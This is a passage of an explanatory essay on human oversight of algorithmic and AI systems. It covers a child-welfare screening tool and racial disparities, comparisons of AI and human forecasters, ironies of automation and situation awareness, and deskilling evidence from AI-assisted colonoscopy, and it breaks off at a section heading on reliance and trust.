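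GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) draws on interviews with workers and observations of them at work. Workers considered the whole report and made allowances for what the algorithmic tool overlooked. One dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's present situation. If Black parents are more likely to have such records, disregarding old ones would narrow the racial gap in decisions.

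A narrower gap does not prove good judgement, however. The gap would also have fallen from 17.9 points to about 7 if workers had ignored the tool in 60% of cases and tossed a coin instead. The study of the wrong scores does suggest that their overrides were better than random.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. A different cut-off could also change the size of the gap. Cheng and colleagues assumed that the tool would order an investigation for every score of 15 or more, which covers 58% of the children, more than the workers investigated.

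Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring reports, it removed about two-thirds of the gap. These reports mostly go to investigation by default, so the tool helped most where it limited people's discretion. Letting reviewers overrule a biased score also lets them act on their own bias.

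The tool's effect on the gap does not seem to have harmed the children. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports that workers dismissed but where a child entered foster care within six months. These became 22% less common for white children and 11% less common for Black children.

Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county, which is a reason for caution. Other changes in the same years could have affected a before-and-after comparison. The overall gap also widened again after its initial fall, though not among the highest-scoring reports. Stapleton and colleagues' figures show a fall of only 0.7 points, but they count children instead of reports and cover a shorter period.

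The two studies are compatible. The gap was smaller when workers used the tool than it would have been with the tool alone, and probably a little smaller than with workers alone. It is harder to tell whether the decisions were also less biased, because some of the gap may reflect real differences in danger, for example from poverty. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to compare children at equal risk and found that the remaining gap fell from about 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. But they measured risk by later placement in foster care, which has the same weakness as the tool's target.

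Other research also gives no reason to assume that people are less biased than software. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another child-protection agency, found that access to a risk score reduced racial gaps in investigations of low-risk children. In recruitment, *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a study in which automated screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters. An organisation has to measure bias in both its people and its software before deciding which should correct the other.

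Reviewers can also dismiss scores too readily. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range. When a score contradicted them, they seldom changed their decision, explaining that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. This explanation is sometimes right, as it may have been with the old prison term. But caseworkers can give it for almost any score, so it doesn't help tell biased scores from good ones.

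### The tool since then

The study of wrong scores and the study by Cheng and colleagues both concern the tool's first version. The county replaced that version in November 2018 with one that no longer used public assistance records, and a third version followed in July 2019.

In April 2022, the Associated Press article *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reported concerns that the Allegheny tool might be unreliable and might harden racial disparities. The county disputed several points, and the university researchers objected to how the article described their work, according to Allegheny County DHS. Oregon stopped using its own tool after similar concerns. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter article highly critical of such tools, states that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by the Allegheny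 tool has been open since 2022 without public findings.

Allegheny County DHS's undated page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as still in use and as a support for professional judgement. According to the Pulitzer Center's version of the Associated Press investigation, families and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores at the time. A parent who can't see a score can't tell the worker that it is based on a wrong record.

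## Predicting events with and without people

The Allegheny tool predicts whether a judge will remove a child from home, but not whether a caseworker's visit would make removal less likely. The county would surely want to know that before sending a caseworker. The lack of a causal model, the fourth weakness on the National Academies committee's list, matters much more for predicting the effect of a visit than for predicting removal.

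### The causal-model argument

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Mica Endsley concluded that systems that learn patterns from data lack the causal model they need to predict future events, simulate possible actions and generalise to new situations. Endsley cited a 2018 book by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie.

Predicting events, predicting the effects of an action and predicting what happens in a new situation are separate tasks, and the argument is weakest for the first. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, although it doesn't cause rain. Someone who knows only this pattern can forecast well as long as the weather and the barometer keep behaving as before. But they would be wrong if they pushed the needle up to keep the rain away. They would also go wrong in a new situation, such as on a high mountain, where the pressure is low whatever the weather.

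The argument also assumes that AI learns only from patterns among events. But language models learn from text, in which people often explain causes, and the models may be able to use those explanations. Experiments are needed to show how well they do so, and the results may differ between the three tasks.

### Forecasting when the world goes on as before

Researchers compare AI forecasters with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

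The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares forecasts made by people and by AI models. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and similar sites, and often concern one-off events. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09. In an earlier round, described in the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

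AI caught up slightly sooner. In April 2026, superforecasters still led AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 (Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, 2026). By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

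In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a superforecasting firm with an obvious interest in the matter, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute has to estimate how those people would have done on later questions, and it accepts that this estimate gets less reliable over time. Another problem is that forecasters are given the market's current price with each market question. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that, by August, none of the forecasters with enough results to test, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore rank near the top by repeating the price, so a tie on these questions is weak evidence of equal judgement.

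Tournaments partly avoid both problems because people and AI answer the same questions at the same time. In February, the forecasting site Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. People took the first two places in the spring Metaculus Cup. In July, Metaculus users gave AI a 15% chance of winning the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The cup ended on 5 September with AI systems in first, second and fifth place.

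A cup covers only four months, and it has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. The entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI cannot predict events. They are compatible with a narrower prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at geopolitical forecasting because chance limits both.

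AI's main advantage seems to be diligence. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen estimates that AI can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The forecaster used to think that people's unspoken knowledge of how things tend to go would keep them ahead of AI, but now suspects that people often rely on it because they lack time for a proper analysis.

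### Thirty startups

Even if AI forecasts as well as the best people, people might still improve its forecasts because they make different mistakes. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested this on 30 American technology ventures that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The ventures launched after the AI models' training data ended, and the researchers collected every prediction before fundraising closed, so nobody could know the results.

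People and models read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. Each model compared every pair of ventures twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more money. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 ventures.

The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the real order. A perfect match scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.74 and put 79% of pairs in the right order. The best investor scored 0.45 and put 67% of pairs in the right order, while the worst investor scored 0.04. The managers' combined ranking scored 0.19.

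Csaszar and colleagues then combined the best model's ranking with the best investor's. The result was 0.67, lower than the model's own score. The size of such a loss depends on how alike the two rankings are. If both get equal weight, the combined correlation is roughly

(m + h) / √(2 + 2c)

where m and h are the model's and the human's correlations with the real order, and c is their correlation with each other. A result of 0.67 implies that c was about 0.58, which is at the top of the range that the researchers report for investors and leading models. If c had been below 0.29, the combination would have beaten the model.

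Equal weights are crude, since the model was much better. With ideal weights, the person's ranking should get some weight whenever h exceeds m × c. The investor's h of 0.45 was barely above m × c, which was 0.43, so even ideal weights would have left the result at 0.74. A weaker investor with a more independent view could have contributed more. If h were 0.30 and c only 0.10, giving the model about three times the investor's weight would raise the result to 0.77.

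All these figures are uncertain because they come from only 30 ventures. Even the gap between the best model and the best investor narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also knew which model was best only after seeing the results, and some other leading models did much worse. A firm that picked a model beforehand could not have counted on 0.74.

The managers did far better at picking the ventures that would raise the most. The five they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, about the same share as the leading models' picks. The best investor's top five raised 50% as much. An investor looking for a few big winners would therefore have done well to follow the managers, even though they ranked the rest poorly.

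Csaszar and colleagues call this loss of accuracy an "augmentation trap". But their experiment tested averaging people's forecasts with the AI's, not teamwork, because no one saw the AI's forecast or its reasons before making their own. Working with AI may not prevent this loss either. They cite an experiment in which language models changed how broadly people thought about a strategic decision but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate. More importantly, everyone in the Kickstarter study had the same summary, so the study cannot show what a real investor might have added after meeting the founders or trying the product.

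### Forecasting the effect of an action

Suppose a shop owner asks an AI what will happen to sales if the shop cuts its prices. Shops tend to cut prices when trade is slow, so sales may be lower in months with price cuts even though each cut raises them. A conditional forecast predicts sales in a month with a price cut, but the owner needs a causal forecast of how much the cut itself would change sales.

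Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. Experts there expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind superforecasters.

An AI can in principle build a causal forecast from conditional ones by comparing cases that differ only in the price cut, with the season, the economy and rivals' prices kept the same. Ten such yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, although no study shows how well it works. The forecast will be misleading if the list omits an important factor. The institute is testing causal forecasts on a strategy game, Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

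People also confuse conditional and causal questions, which is easy to do when reading research on human–AI teams. Moss, Wegner and Zechman (2026), summarised in Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY*, studied 3,141 conversations from early 2024 in which private investors used an AI adviser, almost always to build a portfolio. The more the investors intervened, the lower the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which is its return above that of a safe investment divided by how much the return fluctuates. After two quarters, the ratio was 2.1% lower for each extra message and 9.5% lower if the investor named a particular stock. Returns were no lower, but the portfolios were riskier because investors steered the AI towards recent winners and fewer stocks.

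The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that intervening caused the harm. People who send many messages may like risk, and might have ended up with risky portfolios anyway. But in conversations with several rounds, the last portfolio did worse than the first even though the investor was the same, which counts against this explanation. Some investors may have wanted the extra risk, but it didn't bring them higher returns.

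### People who noticed the missing stock

People did improve results in an experiment on inventory control, which means ordering enough stock to meet demand without paying to store too much. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had 69 people play an ordering game in a classroom. Standard software calculated an order from past demand. A language model could then adjust it, for example because swimsuits sell better in summer. The table shows average profit on a scale where higher is better.

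| Who decides on the order | Score |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the software | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the software | 0.482 |
| The same language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the language model and the software | 0.534 |

The person with both kinds of advice did about 11% better than the language model and software without a person. Baek and colleagues also estimate that, depending on the game, at least 30% to 60% of people did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone.

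People helped most visibly when an order got lost. Suppose a shop orders 100 swimsuits, due in two weeks. If they still haven't arrived after four, a system that counts them as on their way will order too few. The language model sometimes failed to detect that an order was lost, and people intervened.

The players had only the same record of orders and deliveries as the model, but they had a better explanation for the empty shelf, so they knew what to do about it. They could also see the model's reasoning and respond to each order, which the investors in the Kickstarter study could not do. The players' advantage may not last, because a better model could learn to recognise a lost order. The experiment was small, with three sets of sales data.

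### Record heat

Weather forecasting offers a test of the claim that AI cannot handle the unprecedented, because physics-based weather models are close to causal models. They start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations that govern it. AI weather models instead learn from decades of data how the atmosphere tends to change from one state to the next. If learned patterns fail in conditions unlike those in the data, AI models should do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking weather.

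A study led by the statistician Zhongwei Zhang seemed to confirm this. Moneycab's *Physikbasierte Wettermodelle bei Extremereignissen zuverlässiger als KI* reports that leading AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and that they did so by more when a record exceeded the old one by more. The physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts did better.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 41°C and will otherwise reach 36°C. These AI models were trained to minimise squared error, so a perfect one would always forecast the average, 37°C, which is below the record. The physics-based model calculates one possible course of the weather, so it would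 forecast a record one time in five. It would also raise false alarms on days that stayed at 36°C, but a study of only record-breaking days doesn't count those.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared models that produce many possible outcomes, which forecasters can use to estimate probabilities. They tested two AI models against the European Centre's 50 physics-based runs, using temperatures over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, the AI models' Brier scores were 21% and 24% better than those of the physics-based runs. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39% to 45% of record-breaking temperatures were hotter than any of the physics-based runs had predicted, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models.

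A simple statistical correction using the physics-based model's past errors cut the model's missed records to between 9% and 16%. But the corrected model then forecast too many records, and its probabilities were still worse than the AI models'. The AI models also did better when checked against weather station measurements, though not consistently when checked against an older reconstruction of the weather.

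*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the conflicting results by comparing single-outcome models on the same data by several measures. The AI models forecast too few extremes and missed more of them, while the physics-based model raised more false alarms. The physics-based model tended to rank first when the measure covered only extremes that occurred, and AI generally ranked first when it also covered false alarms. Most of the difference came from miscalibration, not from the ability to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones. Which model is more useful therefore depends partly on whether a missed heatwave does more harm than a needless warning.

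Record heat is a fairly mild test of whether AI can forecast unprecedented events. Wessel and colleagues counted a record whenever the temperature in a small area exceeded that area's own maximum from 1979 to 2017 for the same month and time of day, and found nearly 800,000 cases in 2022. A temperature that is new in London may be common in Madrid, and a model trained on data from both places can probably apply some of what it learned from Madrid to London. The study leaves open whether AI can forecast hurricanes or rainfall beyond anything on record.

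Progress in AI itself has been harder to predict, for people as well as machines. In summer 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, within the year. AI has since solved one. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works badly when there are few similar cases.

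### What hurricane forecasters add

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center consult many models before they issue an official forecast, and since 2025 these have included AI models. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett describes the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model, but the center's own figures don't fully support this. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows that Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecast in 2025, from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The gap grew in 2026, and by early September the model was beating official five-day forecasts of storms' paths by as much as 30%, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

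The forecasters did better than the models at predicting when a storm would suddenly strengthen. Five days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, they forecast that it would rapidly become a category 4 hurricane, according to a presentation by NOAA, the center's parent agency. Hogsett recalls that the AI models also picked up Melissa's likely strength early, so the forecasters can't take all the credit. In 2026, DeepMind's model has roughly matched the official forecasts of storm strength. A program that combines several models and corrects their known biases has beaten both, so forecasts can be combined well without people.

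Forecasters also keep the forecast steady. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted path jumped back and forth while the official one moved gradually east. The center accepts some loss of accuracy for steadiness, because a county can't easily plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings every six hours. Forecasters contribute here by understanding how people will use the forecast, but their adjustments count as errors when the forecast is scored only by its distance from the real path.

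### What a person has to know

To improve an AI's forecast, a person has to know something relevant that the AI has not taken into account, and roughly how much it matters. The classic example is the "broken leg": a model predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but a person knows he has just broken his leg. People can still gather facts that no database contains, by visiting a factory or talking to a customer. An investor who picks a stock because its price has risen adds no such information, since the price is public.

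Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 study of four supply-chain companies by Fildes and others, in which small human adjustments to computer forecasts tended to make them worse, while large ones tended to improve them. A likely reason is that people make large changes when they know something definite, such as that a big customer has cancelled, and small ones when the number just looks wrong to them.

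Causal knowledge is useful when it shows that an old pattern is about to end. Suppose a bakery's sales doubled in March and an AI forecasts that they will stay high. The baker knows that sales rose because the bakery across the street closed for repairs, and that it will reopen on Monday. The baker needs both facts to correct the forecast. Someone who knew about the reopening but not why sales had risen could not tell how far they would fall.

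The baker could tell the AI about the other bakery and ask for a new forecast instead of overruling it. This uses the baker's knowledge and avoids the errors people make when they combine forecasts in their heads, but it depends on the AI using the information properly. In the inventory game, the language model had records showing that an order was missing but still sometimes drew the wrong conclusion. Guidance every four rounds did not improve its results, but letting people change each order did.

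## Whether a supervisor can notice trouble and step in

The players in the inventory game decided on every order, so they kept looking at the stock and could see when a delivery was missing. Many people who work with AI instead monitor a system that runs by itself and intervene only if something goes wrong. To intervene, they have to notice the trouble, understand it, and still have the time and skill to deal with it.

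### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. For example, a waterworks operator perceives that the level in a tank is falling, understands that the cause is a burst pipe rather than customers using more water, and projects that the tank will be empty in 20 minutes. An operator who only perceives the falling level doesn't know whether to act. The National Academies committee cites 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed.

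A supervisor is out of the loop when they have lost situation awareness because a machine is doing the work. This can happen because they stop paying attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on earlier experiments to argue that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Organisations also automate work to free people for other tasks, which draw their attention away from the machine.

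Even attentive supervisors can lose track of what the machine is doing, either because it gives them little information or because watching involves them less than making decisions does. In plants that people controlled by hand, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time; the operator in Tempe looked up about one second before the crash.

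People are also poor judges of their own awareness. Mica Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites an analysis of 37 studies that found very little connection between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Both effects may be real, since a driver who doesn't have to steer can sometimes look around more and other times daydream. But drivers who can't tell when their awareness is low won't look harder when they need to.

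### Three warnings about automation

Bainbridge observed that designers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, yet leave those operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate.

Those tasks require skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level, while a novice overshoots, corrects too far and makes the output swing back and forth. An expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may perform like a novice, and will probably have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

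Employers also ask supervisors to check decisions that were automated because a machine makes them better than a person does. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Nobody can verify in real time a calculation that takes more into account than a person can, so the supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. For example, a dispatcher who cannot work out the best routes for 200 lorries can still see that one is heading for a closed bridge.

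According to research by Onnasch and others that the National Academies committee quotes, more automation improves performance when all is well but can worsen it when something fails, because people have come to depend on the machine. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

Endsley's automation conundrum is that the more a machine does, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisor is to know what is going on and be able to take control. If this is right, making a machine more reliable also makes it harder to supervise.

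More reliable machines can still be safer overall. Suppose a machine fails 100 times in 100,000 hours and its supervisor catches 80 failures, leaving 20 uncaught. A better machine fails once in the same time, and its supervisor, who now expects no trouble, would catch only one failure in five. That leaves an average of 0.8 uncaught failures, 25 times fewer. But the supervisor now catches an average of only 0.2 failures instead of 80, so the supervisor gives the company very little protection.

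### Endsley's five ironies of AI

Endsley extended Bainbridge's argument to AI in 2023. Some of the five ironies depend on what AI could do that year.

| Irony | Does it depend on the AI of 2023? |
|---|---|
| AI is still not that intelligent | Yes, almost entirely |
| The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people understand it | No, because machine learning produces no readable rules and the system can change |
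| The more capable the AI, the worse people compensate for its shortcomings | No, because people relax when a system rarely fails |
| The more intelligent the AI, the harder it is to see its limits and biases | Mostly not, though developers may get better at finding them |
| The more naturally the AI communicates, the harder it is to judge its trustworthiness | Partly, because error rates have changed but fluent text can still hide weak evidence |

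Endsley based the first irony largely on the ChatGPT of early 2023, which she thought could only rephrase information and predict the next word. She also said in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* that AI only recognises statistical patterns, a claim that is hard to maintain after AI's later results in mathematics. She inferred from the first irony that AI would not take over tasks completely and that people would therefore have to make up for its limits, but this now has to be shown for each task.

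The second irony has held up better. A pilot can learn the rules of a conventional autopilot from a manual, but even the developers of a machine-learning system often don't know which features of a situation it relies on. Users have to learn from experience what it can do. Endsley cites research in which people formed very inaccurate ideas of how AI worked and were slow to give them up. Even a correct idea can become wrong when the system is updated.

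For the fifth irony, Endsley cites a test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. That figure is out of date, but her main concern was that fluent answers hide the cues people use to judge information, such as its source, its age and whether other data contradict it. More accurate chatbots also hide these cues unless they display their sources.

Four of Endsley's ironies are predictions that a problem will grow as AI improves. She offered little direct evidence for them, since few of the studies compared stronger AI with weaker AI. She relied mainly on research into older automation, where the pattern is well established, so the predictions are plausible but need testing.

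### Choosing what to automate and when

Designers can keep supervisors more involved by choosing carefully what to automate. When a drone searches mountains for a missing hiker, the AI might only mark warm spots on a map, or it might also recommend where to search next. It might fly a route that a person has chosen, or do everything from planning to flying. Researchers call these options levels of automation.

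The National Academies committee concluded from earlier experiments that AI is most useful, and least likely to put people out of the loop, when it helps them understand the situation, as the map does. Recommendations may also help if their reasons are easy to see, although they can bias the decision. An AI that flies a chosen route saves the operator some work but may need extra monitoring. An AI that does the whole job can reduce the workload under normal conditions, but it leaves the operator least aware of the situation. Intermediate levels of automation preserve more awareness, but generally not enough to solve the problem.

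How long the automation stays on also matters. Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that the level of automation mainly affected operators' awareness, while the time spent under automatic control mainly affected their workload. Periods of manual control can keep operators engaged, so some systems alternate between manual and automatic control.

In adaptive automation, the machine switches control between itself and the operator. It might hand back control at set times, or take over when the operator's performance drops. The committee notes that one example, the F-16's ground-collision system, has saved lives but may make pilots complacent. In adaptable automation, the operator switches control and can prepare for the change. The few studies that compare the two generally found that adaptable automation was better for workload and performance, and that operators preferred it. But switching takes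 effort, and operators may be too busy to do it when they most need help.

In playbook control, the operator calls up a preset behaviour, or "play", such as searching a valley, and the software fills in the details within limits that the operator can tighten. This reduced workload in experiments, even in conditions the plays weren't designed for. The committee warned that an operator who queues up many tasks may not notice when one needs attention. As of 2021, nobody had combined plays with the most advanced AI. The same concern applies to many of today's AI agents, which need only a goal and fill in even more of the details themselves.

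Critics such as Dekker and Woods object that levels of automation are unscientific, fix the division of work in advance, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley reply that the levels can change from moment to moment and give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning. Designers have to decide who does what anyway, and the levels let researchers measure how each choice affects people.

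The reply answers the complaint about fixed roles, but the complaint about interchangeability is partly right. Giving a task to a machine changes the work that remains, and as Bainbridge pointed out, taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. The experiments show this effect because they measure the person's workload and awareness, which a list of who does each task leaves out.

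### What a display must show

The person supervising the search drone needs three kinds of information, according to Endsley:

- The state of the world, such as the drone's position, the weather and the places where the hiker might be.
- The state and limits of the AI, including what it has detected, how confident it is, what it will do next and whether it can cope with the conditions ahead.
- The division of work, so that the operator knows whether the AI is checking the images or expects a person to do it.

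A supervisor who sees the state of the world but not what the machine is doing can be misled. Suppose the waterworks tank springs a leak and an automatic valve lets in more water to keep the level steady. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open and can't keep up. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure in this way. A display that also showed the valve opening wider would reveal the leak much earlier.

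Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously so that their supervisors would notice. Endsley wants AI to cope gracefully when it reaches its limits, which could hide the trouble for longer. A system can do both if it keeps working as well as it can and alerts its supervisor when it reaches its limits.

Explanations of how the AI works are useful in training, but a supervisor in a hurry has no time to study them and needs a display that shows what matters at that moment. Researchers call this transparency. Endsley cites two large 2022 reviews in which transparency improved awareness and reduced out-of-the-loop problems.

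Even a perfect display doesn't help someone who is looking elsewhere. The National Academies committee noted that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous or away from the centre of their vision. A failure of reliable automation can easily be all four. People have less reason to look at the display as the system becomes more reliable, and making the display clearer doesn't change that.

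An alarm can attract a supervisor's attention, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Alarms also become less effective when there are too many of them. At a hospital in Montreal, doctors used AI that alerts them to possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* reports that they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures of the day and in 39.9% later. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The benefit of the AI had apparently disappeared by the fourth procedure, although the patients seen later may have differed in ways the study did not measure.

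Alarms also work only if the machine detects the trouble, which Waymo's cars failed to do at some freeway closures. To catch what the machine misses, supervisors need some real work that keeps them watching the situation.

Some failures happen too fast for anyone to step in. A person who supervises software that fights cyberattacks can't approve each move, but can switch the software off or change its rules after seeing what it has done. Bainbridge argued that if a failure takes only seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide that and failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge wrote, they should not build the system.

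### Whether people lose the skill to take over

A supervisor who notices trouble in time still has to know what to do. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that AI erodes this ability. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, and each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, which they used on only some days.

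The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

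The study can't show that AI caused the drop, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. Doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

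Detection with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although such AI usually raises detection in randomised trials. Either something else had changed, such as the patients or the pace of work, or the doctors had become less careful even when the AI was on.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less motivated and less focused without AI to rely on. That would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill, and it might be easier to reverse.

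Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
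|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Only the inexperienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. Neither group's detection rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study.

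Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so any harm might be temporary. But doctors at a Japanese hospital also alternated between procedures with and without AI, and *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in their unaided detection over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived even improved, though they may have improved over that time for reasons other than the AI.

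Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese data found more invasive cancers without AI, and suggested that AI distracts them with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They think the patients in the two groups probably differed, since these cancers averaged 2 cm across and would have been hard to overlook.

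Losing some unaided skill would matter less if the AI were always available and the doctor did better with it than before. In a study of US veterans' hospitals, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell slightly at the others, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The study did not test how well those doctors could manage without the AI.

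Skills can disappear over a longer period. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. By the time their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

People who start their careers with AI may never acquire the skills. Bainbridge raised the same concern about automated plants in 1983, when many supervisors still relied on what they had learned from running the plants by hand. Lenharo reports a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, which they would need to do to supervise a coding AI. The trial covered only one task, so it can't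 show how people learn over months of work.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The National Academies committee cites evidence that periods of manual work help people keep their skills. But nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need to practise working out what is wrong from the information they have. Bainbridge thought that operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they get so little practice on the job.

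## Relying on AI advice only when it is right

A doctor who gets software's opinion on every patient has to decide each time whether to follow it, unlike a supervisor, who may watch a machine for hours before anything needs attention.

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as a common definition, though researchers have not agreed on a single definition. Nobody can meet this standard perfectly, since a person who always knew whether the AI was right would not need its advice.

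### Reliance, trust and agreement

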